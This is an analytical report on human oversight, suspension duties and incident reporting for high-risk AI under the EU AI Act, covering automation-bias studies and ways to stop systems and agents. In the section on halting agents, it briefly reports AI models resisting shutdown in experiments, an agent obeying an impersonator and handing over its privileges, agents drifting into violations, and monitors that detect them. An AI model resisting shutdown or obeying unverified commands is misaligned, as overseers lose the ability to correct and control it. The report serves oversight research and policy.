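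More detailed logs also have drawbacks. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system recorded which customer organisation had used its AI, but not which person had overseen it. Adding names would have meant rebuilding parts of the log-in and logging systems, and could have raised privacy concerns. Using several AI agents adds to the difficulty because, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the evidence for one decision may be spread across several agents' logs.

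Some voluntary standards go further than the Act. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that one from OWASP, a software security organisation, calls for audit logs to record the approver's identity, the time and the outcome whenever an AI takes a security-critical action on its own initiative. Even these logs would not show whether the approver had time to think or permission to refuse. A deployer could show this by keeping a dated list of who may stop the system on each shift, and by timing how long a halt takes in a drill.

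## Whether overseers notice and reject wrong outputs

An overseer who has enough time, permission and information may still accept a wrong output. In experiments, people catch many of an AI system's errors but miss a substantial share, and they also reject some good advice.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to a standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour the software did not mark. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a recruiter rejects a strong applicant because the tool ranked her last. Researchers knew about both problems in aviation and healthcare long before today's AI.

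### Forty clinicians reading knee scans

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI help. Bauer treats the result as a failure of Article 14(4)(b), the provision on awareness of automation bias. The figure is correct but easy to misread without the rest of the results.

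Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI showed its diagnosis and how confident it was. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely.

The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 readings, their mistakes fell from about 1,020 to 290. In 833 readings, a correct AI diagnosis led a clinician to correct a mistake, and in 132, a wrong one misled a clinician who had been right without help. Those 132 make up the 45.5%, so automation bias caused a large share of a much smaller number of errors. The share would have been even higher if the AI had corrected more of the clinicians' own mistakes, because fewer other errors would have remained.

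The published results allow a rough calculation of how often the clinicians resisted the AI when it was wrong, which is more useful for assessing human oversight. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of those. Clinicians who had been right without help changed to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time when the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since people do not always give the same diagnosis when they read the same scan twice.

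The researchers also interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. They had heard about its errors beforehand, but this did not help them recognise its influence on their decisions.

Overseers may do worse in practice than in experiments, because errors are often much rarer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists were given 20 brain scans, half of which contained at least one false alarm from the AI. A radiologist whose software raises a false alarm once in several hundred scans has less reason to stay alert.

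### An AI that discriminates

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether overseers would resist a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay money or keep it. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

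One group of professionals decided without AI. Another used a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

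The participants followed the generic, discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A discriminatory system can evidently shift outcomes even when people ignore much of its advice.

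Most participants would also have earned more by always accepting the AI's advice, whichever model they had, so rejecting a discriminatory recommendation could cost them money. A recruiter with hiring targets may have a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

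Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists can also give AI too little weight. In their experiment, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct this mistake, it is usually better to give a case to a person or to the AI than to both. An overseer who often overrides the system is therefore not necessarily a good one.

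### Explanations, warnings and other remedies

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its output so that people can see when its reasoning is poor. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 by showing nine patient cases to 572 American clinicians, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Systematically biased AI made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations in the form of marked-up images did not offset this loss. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, also lists the idea that explainable AI improves human oversight among mistaken assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

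The evidence on warnings and training is less direct. The Joint Research Centre warned everyone who used the generic model, and all 40 clinicians in the knee-scan experiment had a briefing, so neither experiment shows how much difference the warning or briefing made. Both do show that a single warning or briefing is not enough.

Closer checking looks more promising. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI that pre-selects job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's advice. It also offers early evidence that software design and how employers organise the work matter. If a supermarket chain expects a recruiter to clear 200 rankings an hour, the recruiter probably won't verify them closely.

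Another idea is to hide advice that is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding the AI's less reliable knee diagnoses would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated this by substituting the clinicians' unaided answers and did not test the method on anyone. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, found that hiding some predictions helps when the human is better than the AI, but showing them all works better when the AI is stronger. A deployer would have to know whether the human or the AI was better before choosing.

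*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps earlier reviews, found that they generally offered recommendations or design principles rather than bringing together evidence that remedies work. Some individual experiments do test remedies, including "cognitive forcing", which makes people think a case through before they accept the AI's answer.

### What an override rate can show

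Outside the laboratory, the only available figure is often the override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject. A low rate can mean that staff approve everything without thinking or that the system is nearly always right.

Suppose that e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and f is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects by mistake. Then:

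override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different overseers can have the same override rate, as these invented examples show:

| Outputs that are wrong (e) | Wrong outputs rejected (c) | Correct outputs rejected (f) | Override rate | Wrong outputs accepted per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 150 |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 190 |

The overseer in the top row is perfect, while the one in the bottom row does no better than rejecting outputs at random. To tell them apart, a deployer has to know which outputs were wrong. It could ask a second person to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. It could also plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches, provided no planted error can affect a real person.

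Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and about 100 "validators" review its ratings. A justice department official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agree with the tool in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Official results from 2014 showed that RisCanvi had rated 77% of those who reoffended as medium or high risk, but also 43% of those who did not. An outside researcher calculated that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong.

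The figures do not prove that the validators were approving bad predictions. A medium risk rating can be reasonable even if the inmate never reoffends. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If the validators would usually have reached the same rating on their own, they would often agree with the tool without deferring to it. Prison staff also enter the interview results from which RisCanvi calculates the risk. Someone who disagrees with a rating might change an answer instead of overriding the result, and the override rate would not include this.

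Overrides can also be rare because the rules discourage them. According to GISWatch, Polish job centres used a system between 2014 and 2019 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by scoring their answers. The profile determined what help a person could get. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a profile. A clerk could recognise a wrong profile and still leave it in place, so a low override rate there would be weak evidence of automation bias.

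*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish study of RisCanvi and VioGén, concludes that the AI Act's oversight requirement is ineffective in practice. Police use VioGén to assess the danger to victims of gender-based violence. The study draws on legal sources, technical assessments and official documents. These can reveal weak oversight arrangements, but finding out how often police officers accept ratings they should reject would require a review of individual cases.

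### Whether using AI erodes skill

Overseers often need to be able to do the task themselves to recognise a wrong output. They will also need that ability if the deployer takes the system out of use. Some doctors worry that regular use of AI will erode this ability.

The current debate started with a study from Poland, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, when they used AI on some days but not others, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage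 points.

Something other than lost skill may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so both the patients and the doctors' workload may have changed. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. Lost skill could explain this if it outweighed the AI's help, but so could different patients or more hurried examinations.

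In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

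A prospective trial in Norway has since found no significant loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI use differed significantly from its rate before.

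The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. *Reply to Henry and East*, a letter about another long-term colonoscopy study, reports that doctors maintained their performance without AI but urges caution. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling is therefore plausible but unproven, and occasional practice without AI seems a sensible precaution.

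### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green argued that people cannot do the oversight that policies on government algorithms require of them. He also argued that these policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

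In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians gave the right diagnosis in most of the cases the AI got wrong, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule.

Defenders of oversight can also reply that it often fails because organisations set it up badly. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on responsibility in medicine, argues that clinicians cannot meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. An employer can provide much of this. The Joint Research Centre drew a similar lesson from its hiring experiment. It recommends guidelines on when to override the system, data for decision-makers on their own performance and continuous monitoring of outcomes (EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025).

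This is good advice for deployers, but it does not resolve Green's worry that human oversight makes bad systems seem legitimate. An organisation can appoint an overseer and advertise the appointment without giving that person time or feedback, or checking whether they catch errors. The AI Act reduces this risk by also requiring providers to meet standards for data and accuracy, so the overseer is not the only safeguard. But it does not expressly require deployers to test how many errors their overseers catch. While the Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require tests of human oversight. Deployers could run such tests voluntarily, using planted errors.

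### From rejecting one output to halting a system

Nearly all of this research measures whether people override a single output. A clinician who distrusted the AI's reading of one knee scan could ignore it, but still received the AI's reading of the next scan. In the Polish clinics, the AI switched on and off automatically by date, so the doctors did not decide when to stop using it.

How often overseers override individual outputs is a poor predictor of whether they will halt a system. To halt it, an overseer has to conclude that the system itself is faulty and be willing to disrupt colleagues' work on evidence that may turn out to be weak. A recruiter who reinstates wrongly rejected applicants every day might never do this. Another recruiter might miss most individual errors but stop the tool at once if a colleague showed that its error rate had doubled.

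The Joint Research Centre's experiment came closest to testing this, because about a third of the participants knew they were using a model that could lead them to discriminate. But they could only choose between applicants and could not switch the model off or report it. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If many overseers share that attitude, they may recognise a faulty system and still wait for management to decide what to do.

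## When and how a deployer must suspend use

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. This duty can begin on fairly weak evidence, before anyone has been harmed. It does not cover faults that arise only when the system is used outside its instructions. The Act does not specify how much the deployer must switch off, how it should operate during the suspension, or when it may resume use.

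### What evidence is enough

"Reason to consider" probably refers to the evidence a deployer has, whatever its managers believe. The parallel rule for providers in Article 20 applies to those who "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaches the Act. If having reason to consider something meant the same as believing it, the first "consider" would be redundant. So if a supermarket chain's monthly report shows a sharp rise in the number of women rejected by its CV-sorting tool, the chain can have reason to consider the tool a risk even if no manager has read the report.

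The threshold also seems low. A market surveillance authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider that system a risk, but the European Commission's text of Article 26(5) does not use the word "sufficient". A deployer needs reason to consider only that using the system as instructed "may result" in a risk, so it should not wait to prove the fault or find the cause before suspending use.

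### What counts as a risk

Article 26(5) refers to Article 79(1) for the meaning of risk. Article 79(1) takes its definition from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products on the market. Under Article 3(19) of that regulation, a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or certain other public interests more than is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose, or under the normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of its use.

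Article 79(1) covers only risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so it excludes a system that merely wastes electricity or loses its deployer money.

Regulation 2019/1020 defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, so a small chance of death can matter more than a large chance of a minor injury. It has a separate category of "serious risk", which requires rapid intervention by the authorities. Article 79(1) does not refer to that category, so a deployer must act before the risk becomes serious.

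Neither law states who decides what is reasonable and acceptable. The accuracy figure in the instructions for use is a natural starting point. If scan-reading software with a stated miss rate of 2% starts missing 4% of abnormalities, the hospital has grounds for concern. But staying within the stated figure is not a complete defence. The law professor Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Article 82 deals specifically with high-risk systems that comply with the Act and still present a risk.

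### How quickly the deployer must act

The deployer must inform the authority, and either the provider or the distributor, "without undue delay". The clause about suspension has no time limit of its own, but the better reading is that the deployer must suspend the system at least as quickly as it reports the risk. Suspension is meant to prevent harm while people find out what is wrong, and a literal reading would defeat that purpose by letting a deployer report promptly but leave the system running for a while.

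The acceptable delay presumably depends on how soon someone could be harmed. A supermarket chain could reasonably spend a day checking its figures for a spreadsheet error, provided it sends no rejections in the meantime.

### Three test cases

Suppose the CV tool crashes every Monday and recruiters have to restart it, but it loses no applications. The chain does not have to suspend it, because the fault endangers nobody's health, safety or rights. The chain may still want to tell the provider or stop using the tool. The same crash could be dangerous in software that alerts nurses when a patient deteriorates, because the nurses might assume that no alerts means no patient is getting worse.

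*A dangerous fault found outside the instructions.* Suppose a hospital uses fracture-detection software on children although the instructions limit it to adults, and a radiologist notices that it overlooks some fractures. The hospital is already breaching Article 26(1) and must stop using the software on children. Whether it must also suspend all use and report depends on the cause:

- If the software misreads images from one type of scanner, adults may be at risk too. The hospital then has reason to consider that instructed use is dangerous, so it must suspend the software and report the fault.
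- If the fault affects only children's bones, the suspension duty does not apply, and the hospital need not warn anyone under that rule.

The second outcome is a gap, because other hospitals may be making the same mistake. The borrowed definition of risk covers reasonably foreseeable use, so an authority could find that the software presents a risk because hospitals predictably use it on children. But the hospital that discovered the problem would have had no duty to report it unless it led to a serious incident, and would have an incentive not to, because reporting the fault would mean admitting its own breach.

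A deployer may have to suspend a biased system even if it works as designed, because Article 26(5) bases the duty on risk and does not mention malfunction. Suppose the CV tool gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, as its developers intended, and therefore rejects more women. Discrimination threatens a fundamental right, so the chain must suspend the tool if it has reason to consider that the disadvantage to women goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable.

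A gap in rejection rates between groups of applicants can be ambiguous evidence, because it could reflect a difference in qualifications that an employer may lawfully consider. If the gap remains among applicants with similar experience and nobody can explain it, the employer probably has enough reason to suspend use of the system. An employer that never compares the rates may never discover the gap, so the duty to suspend depends on adequate monitoring.

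### What the provider and the authority must do

After the deployer reports a risk, the provider and the market surveillance authority have duties of their own:

| | Deployer (Article 26(5)) | Provider (Article 20) | Authority (Article 79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to consider that instructed use may present a risk | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act, or awareness that it presents a risk | Sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk |
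| Required action | Suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | For a breach: correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. For a risk: investigate and inform the authority | Evaluate the system and, if it breaches the Act, order its correction, withdrawal or recall |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" for informing | Immediately | No limit for the evaluation; the operator then has at most 15 working days to comply |

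According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the provider must investigate the causes of a risk together with the deployer that reported it. When a deployer suspends a system, it should therefore keep logs and examples and expect the provider to request them.

A provider must correct a system that breaches the Act, but if the system complies and is still dangerous, Article 20 expressly requires only an investigation and a report. A hospital that suspends such a system could therefore be left waiting for a repair that Article 20 does not oblige the provider to make. However, Article 82, as Perez reproduces it, obliges the authority to require measures that remove the risk.

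According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall a system that breaches the Act if the operator does not take adequate corrective action in time. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months. Perez points out that the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have. An authority can therefore act against systems in use as well as those still on sale.

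This procedure is too slow for emergencies. The limit of 15 working days applies only after the authority has found a breach, and the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation. Perez proposes that when a deployer provides credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. That would help deployers, who may otherwise have to leave a system off without knowing whether anyone is examining it.

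The authority's powers began before the provider's and deployer's duties, which start together, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* page. The authority's procedure covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and its start date is 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Article 79* page. An authority that evaluated a hiring tool today could hardly find it in breach of high-risk requirements that do not yet apply, so for now the procedure is mainly useful against systems that breach rules already in force, such as the bans.

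### What deployers must work out for themselves

Suppose a recruiter notices bias in a hiring tool in March and the personnel director hears about it in May. The Act does not specify whether the deployer had reason to consider the tool a risk in March or only in May. If the recruiter was an appointed overseer, March is the better answer, because noticing such faults was part of the job. A later date would let an organisation postpone its duty by passing messages on slowly. The answer is less clear for other frontline staff. A deployer can reduce the uncertainty by telling all staff where to report a suspected fault and naming a person who must decide the same day.

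Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend "the use of that system" and makes no exception for the parts that still work. If a fault affects images from only one of a hospital's five scanners, a literal reading would still require the hospital to stop using the software for all five. The hospital could defend a narrower suspension if it knows the cause and can reliably keep that scanner's images out of the system, because the remaining use would then present no excess risk. Until it knows the cause, it should suspend the whole system.

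A deployer also needs a policy on earlier outputs. If a chain suspends a biased CV-ranking tool on Tuesday, recruiters may still have Monday's rankings. Relying on those rankings is arguably still use of the system, and it exposes applicants to the same bias. The chain should set the rankings aside and review recent rejections, although Article 26(5) does not expressly require it to reopen past decisions.

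**When to resume.** The most natural reading is that the duty to suspend use lasts as long as the deployer has reason to consider the system a risk. New evidence can remove that reason, and Article 26(5) does not require the authority's consent before the deployer resumes use. A provider's statement that it has fixed the problem is some evidence, but the deployer should also test the updated system on the cases that went wrong and on a new sample before any output affects a person.

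Perez found no AI law, standard or company policy that specifies who may approve a return to service or on what evidence. He describes one restart that followed sensible steps, although no statute prescribed them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government had cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and Anthropic trained a filter to block it. The company then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. A hospital could likewise restart its software in one department and have radiologists check every output before restarting it in the others.

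### What a working stop requires

Perez argues that a stop button is of little use without rules and institutions around it. He divides what a stop requires into four elements, which help to show where Article 26(5) is weak:

- **Technical means:** whether anyone can interrupt the system, how quickly, and what damage the interruption might cause. The Act does not define the "safe state" in which the stop function must leave the system.
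- **Authority:** who may stop what, and who can object. Within the organisation, the Act leaves this to the deployer.
- **Evidence:** what justifies a stop. The deployer judges for itself whether it has reason to consider the system a risk.
- **Whose knowledge counts:** whether a stop depends on experts or can rest on what a bystander sees. A rejected applicant may complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account but need not halt anything.

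Perez also distinguishes four types of stop. An escalator has a simple one, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the button. Even so, when a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. The man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another passenger in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

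Trained staff and automatic systems have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because cutting the power at the wrong moment can release the heat or gas that the operators want to contain. On a railway, a passenger may be the first to see the danger, but drivers and controllers must coordinate the halt with the other trains. Stopping AI agents requires several companies to act, because each controls part of the system and none can halt all of it alone.

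A CV tool, like the escalator, can be switched off without physical danger, but a passer-by cannot see bias the way they can see trapped clothing. The overseer of an ordinary office system may therefore find it easy to stop the system but hard to find evidence that they should. This combination does not match any one of Perez's types very well.

### How other laws deal with stopping AI

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act.

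Only three of the seven aim at a system in operation:

- Under the EU AI Act, stopping a running system is up to the overseer and the deployer, and no public authority may operate the built-in stop.
- Under one of the South Korean laws, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
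- Under the Vietnamese law, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities may also require a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibility among the national laws he surveyed.

The other four mostly deal with services or their use. The California law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled a feature for labelling AI-made content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

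The figure of seven in 40 makes such rules look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting these as one gives seven in 28. The total also includes company policies and voluntary standards, which would not normally be legally binding. Perez leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, although some of these contain powers to halt a system. His main finding, that none of the seven fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume, does not depend on the count.

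Perez's criticism of Article 26(5) is only partly convincing. He argues that the deployer monitors the system against instructions the provider wrote, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find the remaining risks. But a deployer can track outcomes itself, even though it often lacks a baseline or knowledge of how the provider tested the system. Perez's proposal to give deployers access to the provider's testing records, with safeguards for confidential material, would directly address these gaps.

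### Why AI agents are harder to halt

Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its CV tool with an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants, books interviews and orders background checks. The agent runs on one company's model and another company's servers, and it uses the chain's email and calendar accounts. If it starts rejecting people unfairly, the chain can intervene at several points, but no single intervention would stop everything.

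The table summarises the six places that Perez identifies:

| Place to intervene | Who usually controls it | Why the halt may be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent may use another tool for the same task |
| The server running the agent's software | Deployer or cloud company | The software can start again elsewhere |
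| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's software keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Existing export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Logs may be lost, and effects elsewhere remain |

The chain's most practical option is to revoke the agent's access to its accounts. The model only produces text, which ordinary software turns into an email or a booking. Without the email password, that software cannot send another rejection from the chain's address, whatever the model produces. But revoking access does not recall emails already sent, and an outside company may continue background checks that the agent has already ordered.

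An abrupt halt can add to the damage. If the agent has cancelled fifty interviews and rebooked only twenty, stopping it leaves thirty people without an appointment. The chain would do better to block new tasks first, then complete or reverse those in progress, and finally close the accounts, keeping a record throughout. None of the instruments Perez surveyed prescribes such a sequence. The chain would have to write its own before deploying the agent, since few people could devise one during an emergency.

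Contracts matter more for agents because the law does little to make the companies involved cooperate in stopping one. Article 25(4) requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance, but it does not cover what they owe each other when someone must halt the system. If the supermarket chain sold the agent under its own name, it would become the provider under Article 25, and the main duty to correct the system could pass to a company that cannot change the model. The original provider would then have to cooperate and offer reasonable technical access, mainly to help the chain show compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues call this wider difficulty the "many hands problem" and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it.

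It can also be hard to tell when an agent's behavior has become bad enough to justify halting it. According to Perez, agents in realistic settings tend to drift into violations through a series of steps that each look sensible. In one study he cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps in advance. A deployer can prepare for drift by setting limits beforehand, as Baum and colleagues propose. For example, the chain might have the agent pause if it rejects more than a set number of applicants in an hour.

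Deployers also need a way to verify who is giving a stop command. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had adopted its owner's display name. In some experiments, AI models have also resisted being shut down, so deployers should be able to stop an agent without its cooperation.

### The case against suspending too easily

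Suspension has drawbacks, and a deployer that suspends a system at every warning may do more harm than good. The main arguments against suspending too readily concern false alarms, interrupted services and the loss of any workable alternative. Perez covers all three with arguments and examples, but does not measure how often suspensions go wrong.

False alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a hospital tests its scan-reading software every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The hospital will get two or three false alarms a year, so if a real fault appears once every two years, about five alarms in six will be false. The hospital could repeat the test on a second batch before suspending use. The chance that both tests give a false alarm is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is about once in eight years. But if each test detects a real fault 80% of the time, both will detect it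 only 64% of the time, and patients remain exposed to any fault while the hospital waits for the second result.

It is unclear whether Article 26(5) allows a hospital to wait for a repeat test before suspending use, because a single alarm may already be "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk. The hospital would be in a stronger position if a second radiologist read every scan independently until the repeat test was complete. If one error could kill someone, the hospital should suspend use before repeating the test.

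Fear of false alarms can also lead organisations to make stopping too difficult. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it worried that pranksters would press them and make passengers fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a passenger. London allows anyone to stop an escalator in an emergency and fines people who activate an emergency system without reasonable cause. A deployer of an AI system could require a review within hours of any stop, so that a mistaken stop does little harm.

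Suspending a system may harm the people it serves. If a hospital's faulty software now overlooks 4% of abnormalities rather than 2%, but its radiologists overlook 7% working without it, suspending the software would cause more missed diagnoses. Article 26(5) has no exception for this case. The hospital's best argument is that the software does not present a risk in the legal sense, because a 4% error rate is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose when the alternative is worse. This argument is plausible but untested, and it works only if the hospital knows how its radiologists perform without the software. It would also be weaker if the provider could quickly restore the old error rate.

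American lawmakers have considered the disruption that shutting down an AI system can cause. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, taking into account whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, also addresses this risk but has not become law.

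The third argument is that a deployer may no longer be able to do the work without the system. Suppose the supermarket chain receives 6,000 applications a week. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 500 hours, the weekly work of more than twelve full-time recruiters. If the chain has cut its recruitment team to four since it bought the tool, the team can read fewer than a third of the applications. The chain might still comply by closing some vacancies or reading a random sample, but managers who expect that disruption will be slow to conclude that they have reason to suspend.

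The Act does little to prevent this. Article 15(4) allows providers to make a system more robust through backup plans but does not oblige deployers to keep a way of working without the system. Perez finds no such duty in the other AI instruments or in existing rules on business continuity, although the continuity rules he cites are all American. He proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. He would also require offline copies of essential records and a delay before an agent's most harmful actions become irreversible.

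Deployers can adopt much of this without waiting for a new law. The chain could hold every rejection for 24 hours, which would give recruiters time to cancel a faulty batch. It could also screen applications by hand for one week each quarter, to keep its recruiters in practice and learn how many extra staff a longer suspension would need.

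## Reporting serious incidents

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to report grave harm that a high-risk AI system has already caused. This duty begins once the deployer has identified a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines by the harm that results.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is still the fullest explanation of that definition, although it leaves some examples blank. Its interpretations are only proposals, but deployers have nothing better to plan with.

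### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

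The Act does not define "incident". The Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to meet the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Examples include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. None of these is a serious incident unless it leads to one of the four harms.

The Commission borrows its list of serious harms to health from guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, but also temporary impairment of a body function, a longer hospital stay and a clinically relevant increase in the length of an operation. If scan-reading software overlooks a fracture and the patient must stay in hospital two more nights, the hospital probably has a serious incident to report.

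**Critical infrastructure.** A disruption is reportable under this heading only if it is both serious and irreversible. The Commission would call it irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure must be rebuilt, essential records are permanently lost, or a wrecked substation would take years to replace. If an AI controller blacks out a city for twelve hours before engineers restore the power, the disruption is serious but not irreversible, so it is not reportable under this heading. It would be reportable under the first heading if somebody died because a ventilator lost power.

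Infringement of **fundamental rights** is the only harm that the Act does not qualify with the word "serious", but the Commission reads it as covering only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. On this reading, a bank would not have to report unlawfully refusing a single customer.

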